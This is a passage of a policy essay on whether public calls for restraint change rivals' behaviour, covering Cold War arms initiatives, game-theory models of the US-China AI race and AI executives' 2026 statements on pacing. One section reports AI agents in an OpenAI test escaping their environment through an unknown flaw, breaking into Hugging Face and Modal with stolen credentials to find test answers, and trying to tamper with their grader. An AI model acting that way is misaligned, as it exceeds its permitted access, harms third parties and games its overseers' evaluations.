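He seems to have announced this without discussing it with Moscow first, but the United States later tried to show that it was keeping its word. It began destroying its stocks in July 1971, with wide press coverage, and converted its facilities to other uses. The Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit one of these facilities. Bidgood and Revill call this demonstrative verification, in which a government lets others see what it has done although no treaty requires it to.

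The Soviet Union had wanted a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. In August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that its position was changing, and by the end of March 1971 it had submitted a draft treaty on biological weapons alone. That August the two superpowers presented identical drafts. States began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, nearly two and a half years after Nixon's speech.

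The Soviet Union signed too, but then ran a large secret biological weapons programme in violation of the convention. In October 1985 the United States wrote to the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, that it had found the Soviet Union in breach. RRCHNM, a centre for digital history, has published the letter. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. The convention did not provide for routine inspections, which might have exposed the programme. Bidgood and Revill quote the scholar Nicholas Sims as saying that the superpowers "rushed" and "gutted" the original British draft.

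The Soviet Union had other reasons to sign. Its relations with China were deteriorating, the arms race was expensive, and both superpowers cared more about their talks on nuclear weapons and missile defence. Nixon's announcement probably made a separate treaty on biological weapons easier to negotiate, but the Soviet Union might have agreed to one anyway to help those talks. The Soviet Union also gave up little by signing if it did not intend to comply, so its signature was weak evidence of restraint, as Aumann's argument would suggest.

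The secret programme is harder to explain. If the Soviet leadership believed Nixon, it might have seen a chance to get ahead while the United States held back. If it did not believe him, it might have feared falling behind. Some evidence suggests disbelief. Sergei Rogov, the head of a Moscow institute that studied the United States, told Western researchers that the Soviet military would not have trusted American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. Opening a converted laboratory to visitors could show that the United States no longer made weapons there, but not that it had stopped making them elsewhere.

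If Rogov is right, the Soviet military did not think the Americans had really stopped, so the case does not support the view that restraint backfires because the rival exploits it. The case gives some support to the view that statements prepare the way for later agreements, but the agreement did not change what the Soviet Union did. The case also counts against the view that sacrifices make statements believable, because the United States destroyed its weapons in public and still failed to convince the Soviet military, which it most needed to reassure.

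### Testing the explanations

Bidgood and Revill suggest several reasons why some initiatives get a better response. Steps that are irreversible and require sacrifice may be more convincing, existing trust may help the rival interpret them correctly, and private notice may make them look less like propaganda. The rival may also find it easier to respond if its weapons programmes have plateaued or if it needs to save money.

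| | Nuclear tests, 1985 | Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Biological weapons, 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the speaker easily reverse the step? | Yes | Not after destroying the weapons | Not after destroying the weapons |
| Trust between the two sides | Low | High | Low |
| Rival's relevant weapons programme | Expanding | Largely complete | Expanded in secret after 1972 |
| Private notice to the rival | A letter a day before | A letter, briefing and call hours before | Apparently none |
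| Rival's need to save money | Weak | Severe | Moderate |
| Rival's response | Kept testing, but discussed verification | Promised similar cuts in eight days | Signed a treaty, then violated it |

Nearly all the favourable conditions were present in 1991 and absent in 1985, so those two cases alone cannot show which conditions mattered most. The 1969 case is more useful because some conditions were present and others were absent, but its lesson depends on what counts as a response. Nixon's initiative succeeded, without much trust or any private notice, if the treaty counts as the response, but it failed if the measure is Soviet conduct, even though the United States destroyed an entire class of weapons.

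Gorbachev's two test moratoriums make a better comparison, because he used the same measure both times. He announced the second in October 1991, a year after the last acknowledged Soviet test, so he again seemed to be giving up little, and he could again resume testing whenever he liked. But this time members of both parties in the United States Congress responded with a bill to halt American testing for a year, which became law in October 1992. Bidgood and Revill, citing the physicist Frank von Hippel, report that the United States has not resumed testing since.

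How much the Soviet Union gave up therefore cannot explain why the American response changed. Trust had grown, but the United States had also largely finished its nuclear build-up and had a federal deficit of about $200 billion. Even then, Congress had to act. Only days before the second moratorium, Bush had told Gorbachev that he was reluctant to discuss testing. This supports the idea that a public statement can influence a rival through its legislature when its president is unwilling to respond.

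The evidence that private notice helps is weak. Reagan received about a day's warning in 1985, which was longer than Gorbachev got in 1991. Bush telephoned Gorbachev and asked for his reaction, but Koch says the late notice ruled out detailed consultation. When Bush announced a second set of cuts in January 1992, Yeltsin seems to have had more warning and gave a detailed reply the next day. Longer notice may have helped him prepare, but relations were already good. Private notice is still sensible, since it takes little effort and removes one reason for suspicion.

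Budgets mattered more in 1991. Bidgood and Revill relate Chernyaev's account that many senior Soviet officials doubted Bush's offer was genuine and needed persuading. The prospect of saving money may have helped, because the Soviet Union would save whether or not Bush was sincere. The Soviet Union did not take every opportunity to save, though. Officials seriously considered scrapping all the country's nuclear bombers, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, rejected the idea.

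Bidgood and Revill conclude that a rival already needs a fair amount of trust to interpret a unilateral step correctly. This resembles Gray's paradox, since it means such steps work best between governments that need them less. Distrust does not fully explain 1985, however. Reagan's officials distrusted Gorbachev, but they also wanted to test new weapons, and still wanted to after he offered inspections.

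The state of the rival's weapons programmes therefore seems to explain the American refusal better than distrust does. When a country has finished developing its weapons, it gains less by pressing ahead alone, and a prisoner's dilemma may become a stag hunt, in which a promise can make a difference. But such a country is also more likely to hold back without a promise, which makes it harder to tell what the promise achieved.

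### Three cases from one rivalry

The study covers only three cases, but its five explanations, each either present or absent, can combine in 32 ways. Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that this limits how far their findings apply elsewhere. They also chose well-known initiatives that had some later diplomatic success, so the cases may make initiatives look more effective than they usually are.

The cases also influenced one another. American evidence that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention was one reason to distrust its promises in 1985. Gorbachev's 1985 test moratorium failed to stop American testing, but his persistence with it may have contributed to the trust that helped Bush succeed in 1991.

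Some experts describe more recent cases in the study's annex. In February 2019, the day after the United States announced that it would leave a treaty banning intermediate-range land-based missiles, Russia promised not to deploy such missiles in any region until the United States did. The United States had accused Russia of already violating the treaty, and it showed no interest in discussing the promise until early 2022. Russia ended its moratorium in August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich thinks the moratorium somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe, but he acknowledges that Russia may simply have been unable to build many of the missiles.

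India and Pakistan have done better with nuclear testing. Each has kept a unilateral moratorium since both carried out tests in 1998, without a binding agreement and despite repeated crises. Rabia Akhtar points out that both countries are still modernising their nuclear forces and deeply distrust each other. But each can detect the other's nuclear explosions much more easily than it could detect a secret biological weapons laboratory, and if either resumed testing, the other might follow.

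## Would both sides of the AI race rather stop?

India and Pakistan each seem to prefer that neither test nuclear weapons. Much of the dispute about public statements on AI depends on whether the United States and China likewise prefer a mutual pause. If each would stop once it was confident that the other would, they are in a stag hunt, and public statements can help. Otherwise, they are closer to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and statements can do very little.

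Researchers disagree about which game describes the AI race. The research organisation RAND called its 2026 model *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. The answer depends mostly on how likely a racing state is to lose control of its AI, how bad that would be, how much winning is worth and how close the race is.

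### When fear of disaster changes the game

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, each able to go faster by skimping on safety. The danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also grows when teams know more about one another's progress, since a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners. But the model assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a bitter enemy, which favours racing.

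*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at virtually all economically relevant work. In the model, disaster is worse than defeat. A state that shows restraint pauses to make its system as safe as possible, and may still finish first. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its system, which is a disaster for both states. A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0.

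The table applies the paper's formulas to two evenly matched states. A state that races alone wins 82 percent of the time. The first column shows the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe win.

| Cost of losing control | Both restrain | Restrain alone | Race alone | Both race | Confidence in the rival needed to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.28 | No amount is enough |
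| 2 | 0.50 | −0.06 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.43 | 0.08 | −0.33 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.50 | −1.04 | −0.53 | −1.08 | None |

When the cost is 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a stag hunt at a cost of about 1.6, and above about 8.9 a state does better to hold back even if it is certain its rival will race. A promise of restraint can therefore matter only when the cost is between about 1.6 and 8.9. A convincing warning can also matter below 1.6, if it raises a government's estimate of the cost.

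Coming second is less frightening if the loser shares some of the benefits. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the game is a stag hunt when the cost is between about 0.8 and 5.9. Uncertainty about who would win also makes racing less attractive.

The result is more sensitive to the chance of losing control. Suppose the speed advantage from racing stays the same. If losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good, a state will match its rival's restraint only if the chance of losing control is at least 13 percent. If losing control is five times as bad, 6.5 percent is enough. A government that puts the chance at 1 percent would match its rival's restraint only if it thought losing control was about 38 times as bad as a safe win is good.

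Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. But the model depends on what governments believe, which may be very different. A leader who shared the researchers' fears and took human extinction seriously would probably put the harm far above 8.9, and would then stop without waiting for anyone else. No leading AI power has stopped, which suggests that their leaders think the danger is smaller or more distant.

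The paper's evidence that governments are becoming more worried consists mainly of expert letters, opinion polls and official steps taken in 2023 and 2024. President Trump revoked one of those steps, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, in January 2025. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. That is a reason to be careful with the claim that a moratorium may be closer than people assume, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

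### A leader and a follower

The game changes again if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both raced or both held back. If the leader holds back and the follower races, the follower's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent.

| | Evenly matched | One state clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at which the leader restrains if the follower does | 1.6 | Any cost |
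| Cost at which the leader restrains even if the follower races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Cost at which the follower restrains if the leader does | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Cost at which the follower restrains even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

If the harm from losing control is 2.5, the leader does best to show restraint and the follower does best to race, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. Promises from the leader are useless here, because the follower would race even if it believed them. Evidence about the danger might still work, if it persuaded the follower that the harm would exceed 3.6.

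Above 3.6, the leader has its own reasons to hold back, and the follower will hold back if the leader does. The two can still end up racing if the follower doesn't know how seriously the leader takes the danger. A leader that has talked about victory for years may have trouble explaining that it is now frightened.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar effect in people playing a simplified race.

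### Does a shared disaster deter anyone?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player equally, no matter who causes it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares moving first with letting someone else move first. Greater danger therefore doesn't deter anyone from moving first. Players may deploy their AI early even when they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had.

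This reasoning is sound for a state that cannot stop its rival. If the rival is about to deploy a system with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, the danger is 15 percent whether the state stands aside or deploys an equally dangerous system first, but by deploying first it gains the benefits of winning the race.

In the model Roussel and colleagues use, restraint reduces the danger. A state that restrains against an evenly matched racer still has an 18 percent chance of finishing first, and if it does, the disaster never happens. If both states restrain, the danger disappears. The cancellation therefore explains why a state would race against a rival that is sure to race, but it does not by itself show that the state would race against one willing to wait. The two models differ mainly over whether a rival might realistically wait, and a public statement can be relevant to that question.

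### Companies that can respond to each other

In these models the players cannot change course after seeing what the others do. But *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the companies' top speed. When the more capable company's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible, and it becomes more likely as the gap grows. Pacing means keeping the more capable AI level with safety research.

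A company's profits grow with its own progress and shrink with its rival's. The first column below converts one of the paper's examples into yearly rates for a company that discounts future profits at 10 percent a year. The second applies the paper's formulas to companies that grow mainly by taking each other's customers. In both columns, safety research advances at half of top speed. The danger is the average yearly chance of disaster that would make racing equally unattractive.

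| | Fudenberg and Koh's example | Companies taking each other's customers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in profit from a company's own progress | 6.7% a year | 60% a year |
| Loss of profit from its rival's progress | 3.3% a year | 55% a year |
| Danger below which pacing cannot last | 1.7% a year | 2.5% a year |
| Danger above which all-out racing cannot last | 3.3% a year | 30% a year |

Between the two danger levels, the companies can settle into either racing or pacing, as in a stag hunt. That range is much wider when they are fighting over the same customers. Racing together then earns them little, so they give up little by pacing together, but a company that slows down alone loses a great deal. Fierce competition therefore makes each company's choice depend more on what it expects the other to do, though it does not necessarily make restraint impossible.

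Suppose the danger in the first example is 3 percent a year and one company has a small lead. Racing is worth 10.3 years of current profits to the leader. Slowing down and letting the rival catch up is worth 11.1 years if the rival then paces with it, and 10.2 if the rival keeps racing. The leader should therefore slow down if it sees more than about a 17 percent chance that the rival will join it. A credible public pledge from the rival could easily raise the leader's estimate above that level.

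Secrecy makes this harder, because a company can build a lead with unreleased models. In the second example, with a danger of 5 percent a year, pacing survives even if companies can hide their progress for up to about 13 months. At 3 percent, it survives only if they can hide it for less than three months.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that transparency helps. In the 2016 model, a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners, and nobody can respond afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can use information to detect that a rival has stopped pacing, and then respond. So a statement that reveals how capable a company's models are can be harmful, while inspections that show whether the company is keeping a promise can be useful.

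The model leaves out a lot. In it, companies care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and safety research advances at the same speed whatever they spend on it. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies cared about the harm to everyone else. Also, nobody can measure the yearly chance of disaster well enough to say whether it is nearer 1 percent or 5 percent.

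### One rule for every company

More companies can make the problem worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical number of firms, they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though they expect its arrival to leave them worse off. A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose the winner gets 10, and if any firm succeeds, every firm loses 2 from the resulting risk.

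With four firms, each has a one in four chance of winning and expects 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so all of them would rather race than have everyone stop. With ten firms, each expects 1 − 2 = −1, so all of them would prefer a general halt, which is worth 0. But a firm that drops out alone gets −2, because the other nine carry on, so it stays in. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms may want a slower race but find it hard to slow down on their own.

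A government can solve this problem for the companies under its jurisdiction by imposing one limit on all of them. The ten firms should welcome the limit and the four should oppose it, so a company's request for regulation is evidence of which situation it thinks it is in. The evidence is weak because established companies may also hope that regulation will keep out new ones.

No authority can impose a limit on both the United States and China. Each government's priorities also differ from those of its companies. A government should care more than a company about a disaster that would kill its citizens, but it may also care more about military power, and therefore about winning. American companies could be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma that Congress has the power to end, while Congress holds back because it thinks the country is in another one with China.

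### What Chinese officials have said

President Xi Jinping gave the most authoritative Chinese statement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the official text of the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he called for early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. He said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

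Stanford's DigiChina project asked specialists about the speech, and their responses in its *Forum* were cautious. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said the speech contained Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but she thought it unclear whether China's leaders share the international AI safety community's concerns. An essay published a day earlier in the Communist Party's main theory journal suggested a broader idea of control that includes preserving human judgment. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group saw a meaningful change now that Chinese models are near the frontier, though she could not tell whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

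The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, has collected similar statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations wanted humanity to have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries". In September 2026 China's main standards body for AI and cybersecurity discussed AI that improves itself and asked whether it might develop beyond human control.

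MIRI's quotations from Xi match the official text, but the selection is one-sided. In the same speech, Xi urged countries to seize a "historic opportunity" to encourage open source, and compared AI in China to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". None of the government statements in the collection proposes a halt. The closest statement comes from Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

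When American executives called for an AI slowdown in September 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei's essay, which prompted the exchange, also asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China, so the reply was not necessarily a refusal to slow down.

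Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI but does not speak for the government, was more direct at a forum in Hong Kong that December. He said that "development is paramount" and that China should not hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the remarks from the South China Morning Post.

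The Chinese government therefore appears to want international rules and some protection against losing control of AI. Whether it would accept a joint halt is much less clear. Its calls for rules may also be meant to reduce the American advantage, as Goldstein suspected.

### Would a follower accept a freeze?

A Stanford index put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 (cited in Hajdari, 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*). But Chinese developers have less computing power, partly because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China.

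Suppose China is six months behind the United States, and a freeze would keep it there. If China expects to cut the gap to two months by continuing, the freeze would leave it four months further behind than it would otherwise be. If it expects a chip shortage to widen the gap to a year, the freeze would leave it six months closer. The effect on the United States would be the reverse. So if the two governments agree on how the gap would change without a freeze, the freeze puts one of them at a disadvantage, and only fear of disaster could persuade that one to accept it. Both could welcome a freeze if each feared losing ground without it.

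Chinese commentators tend to see a slowdown as a trap. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarizes a Chinese state newspaper, quotes experts who think that Americans for and against slowing down both want to contain China. These sources are hardly neutral, but one would expect this suspicion from a country that is behind and thinks it is catching up.

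China might accept a ceiling more readily than a freeze, because the leader would stop at a certain level of capability and the follower could continue until it reached the same level. Pacing works this way in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader holds back while its rival catches up and can still be better off because it avoids the danger. The American government would have to be frightened enough to choose to give up its lead.

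China's support for open models complicates any limit on AI development. Anyone can download an open-weight model and develop it further, and its publisher cannot take it back. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, sees open models as a chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. A halt would mean giving up some of that influence. Schaefer does, however, expect stricter testing before models are released.

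Yet the same policy suggests that Beijing may not see AI as a winner-take-all contest. A government that expected the next model to bring lasting supremacy would be unlikely to let its companies give that model away. If China thinks second place is tolerable, it has less reason to race, and the stag hunt begins with less fear. But this inference is limited, because Beijing could keep later, more powerful models secret. Some Chinese companies are also more ambitious. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

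### What the American government wants

The American position is plainer. The Trump administration declared a race for global dominance in its AI Action Plan. Then, in July 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to promote American AI as the best available and to describe attempts to build rival systems from scratch as a waste of money, according to a Reuters report that Hajdari cites. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November, Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

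None of this proves that the United States would race against a China that had verifiably stopped. Even a government in a stag hunt tries to win if it expects its rival to race, and Xi was not offering to stop. But Trump rejected global rules in general, which is some evidence that he values American freedom of action more than restraint by both sides. The two governments have still agreed on narrower steps, including a September agreement on a channel for discussing AI safety and a November agreement on human involvement in military decisions.

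A shrinking American lead would change what each government has reason to accept. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a clear leader slows down alone once losing control would be 1.4 times as bad as a safe win would be good. When the rivals are level, that threshold rises to 8.9, while the threshold for the follower to join in falls from 3.6 to 1.6. If China catches up, the United States will have less reason to slow down by itself, but the two may find it easier to agree to slow down together.

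## What AI companies' public calls for a slowdown changed

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. No lab complied, and that July, Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company.

The labs made promises during those six months. In July, Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I.* (2023) reported that seven American companies had made commitments to the White House meant to ensure their AI products were safe before release. Eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). But a company can test one model while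 it trains the next, so it could make these commitments without trusting its competitors to do anything.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. He compares looking for the dangers of AI in the models of that time to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now favours a slower pace, but he says the models changed his mind. That counts against the idea that the 2023 letter helped bring about the calls he and others made in 2026, although it may have made the idea of a slowdown more familiar.

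The calls of 2026 are a better test of the five views because some of them came from people who could order a slowdown. If public statements change nothing, the companies should have gone on as before. If statements help companies coordinate, one company's statement should have made others readier to slow down. If statements are informative only when the speaker stands to lose something by them or attaches a condition, competitors should have responded to specific promises and ignored general appeals. On the preparation view, new checks or agreements should have come first and a slowdown only later. On the backfire view, competitors should have sped up.

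### The July breach and the employees' petition

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. OpenAI had been measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and concluded that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test. Nolan reports that the models used stolen credentials to break in. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI realised that its test was responsible.

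Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios, and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of competing labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. They did not ask any company to slow down.

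The petition's website lists 1,171 signatories, slightly fewer than the press reported. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. Those who added comments did so in a personal capacity, but the petition also had some corporate backing. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

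The signatories did not all want the same thing, so a signature revealed little about what kind of slowdown the signer would accept. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. The Decoder quotes reservations from signatories. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new tools would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

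John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the petition "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge can matter a great deal when several companies have to act together. Suppose four labs are in a stag hunt, where joint restraint works only if all four take part. With the usual payoffs, a lab needs a two-thirds chance that the other three will take part before it will do so itself. If one lab gives each of the others a 0.7 probability of taking part, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all three will is 34 percent. If public signatures raised each probability to 0.9, the chance would be 73 percent, and the lab would take part.

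But the signatories also wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that became common knowledge too. A lab's leaders could learn from the petition that senior scientists elsewhere shared their worries but expected everyone to keep racing until somebody built a way to coordinate. The petition therefore gave no company a reason to slow down that August. It was better suited to persuading companies and governments to work on tools for coordination, and Schulman wanted the labs to start on that without waiting for the US government.

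The US government was already supervising AI more closely by then. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government test their models. Over the next two months, the administration forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to restrict the release of one of its own.

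On 4 August, a week after the petition, the White House met the leading companies, and the meeting led to a voluntary system of government review. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to end confusion about how the government regulates frontier models. The restrictions had caused much of that confusion, so the meeting would probably have happened without the petition.

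### Nine hours in September

At 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) describes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* how the heads of three competing labs had responded by that evening.

| Time | Speaker | What he said | What he offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Companies must pace the frontier | To let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic |
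| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| 12.30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | He agreed on the need to pace | To admit evaluators too, as he said within days |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction was correct, but the details needed work | Nothing specific |

Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give independent evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, for which they would need government help, partly for legal reasons. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Democratic governments would meanwhile try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to giving evaluators this access.

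He also limited how far companies should slow down. If American companies slowed by more than their lead over Chinese developers, he argued, the Chinese developers would pull ahead and endanger national security. With a six-month lead, American companies could spend up to six months on extra safety work. If the lead shrank to two months, they would have at most two months for that work, even if the danger had grown.

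ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei described several levels of ambition for agreements with China and other rivals. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that slowing such AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

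The essay changed what other executives said, since Musk and Altman endorsed it by name within hours. The coordination view would predict this, at least for public statements, because it is easier to call for a slowdown when a competitor has just done so. But Altman was already close to Amodei's position. He had talked about pacing in July, and the day before the essay appeared he told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Musk's support was more surprising, because he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls.

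The phrase "pacing the frontier" had become a focal point. The employees used it in July, Amodei used it in his title, and Altman repeated it. But none of the four executives proposed a speed, and Berkowitz doubted whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

President Trump objected, and ABC News listed his pushback among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. When he met Xi later that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His opposition mattered because most of Amodei's plan needed government help. Without that help, companies could still admit evaluators or slow down on their own, but agreeing on a common pace would be much harder.

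### Why the executives spoke when they did

Amodei wanted a slower pace because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because of the July breach, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to tamper with the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. OpenAI had disclosed the breach more than seven weeks before his essay, so the breach does not explain why he published when he did.

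Closer to the date, an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned publicly that AI threatened humanity. ABC News reports that the executives' statements came after this warning. If the resignation influenced Amodei, then a public statement did have an effect in September, but it came from an employee who had given up a job to make it. That would fit the view that statements are more persuasive when the speaker gives something up to make them. However, ABC News gives only the order of events, and Amodei does not list the resignation among his reasons.

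Congress was another source of pressure. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and lawmakers were urging Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Executives who feared a crackdown would have had reason to speak in September whether or not they thought AI had become more dangerous. But the pressure from Congress may have resulted partly from earlier statements, including the employees' petition.

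Critics also suspected commercial motives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A company in that position could gain from rules that held everyone to the same pace. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, people would know that their calls for a slowdown were an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit.

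Anthropic's lead cannot explain why OpenAI and SpaceX agreed, since a rule that froze everyone's position would have kept those two companies behind. All the large companies might still welcome rules that made it harder for new competitors to enter. Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's share sale is some evidence of sincerity, because a sale could have raised a lot of money. It would be stronger evidence if outsiders knew that OpenAI had otherwise been ready to sell.

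Sacks was asking for a costly signal, and Altman partly accepted the challenge. He said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That made it harder for OpenAI to blame the law for inaction on safety, but Altman did not promise to slow its model development.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Six companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House on 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the meeting. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Some auditors will come from outside the companies. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary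 Super Intelligence Accord* notes that the accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules, although the White House was considering giving it legal force.

These measures concern how companies check their models, not how fast they develop them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Much the same happened in 2023, when campaigners asked for a pause and companies promised the White House safer products. A president who wants American companies to stay ahead can accept audits much more easily than a slowdown. Companies can too, because an audit does not give a competitor the lead.

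The plan for outside evaluators is the best evidence that a statement changed what companies did. Amodei committed Anthropic to it on 12 September, and Altman soon said OpenAI would follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November and that the accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Fear of another breach, or of Congress, could explain why the companies offered something, but it is less likely to explain why they chose the measure Amodei had just proposed.

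This resembles the unilateral initiatives of the Cold War, though Amodei risked much less than Gorbachev did when he stopped nuclear tests. Evaluators may embarrass a company, but they do not stop it from training models. A company that meant to race could also admit them, so Altman's promise to admit them was weak evidence that OpenAI would slow down.

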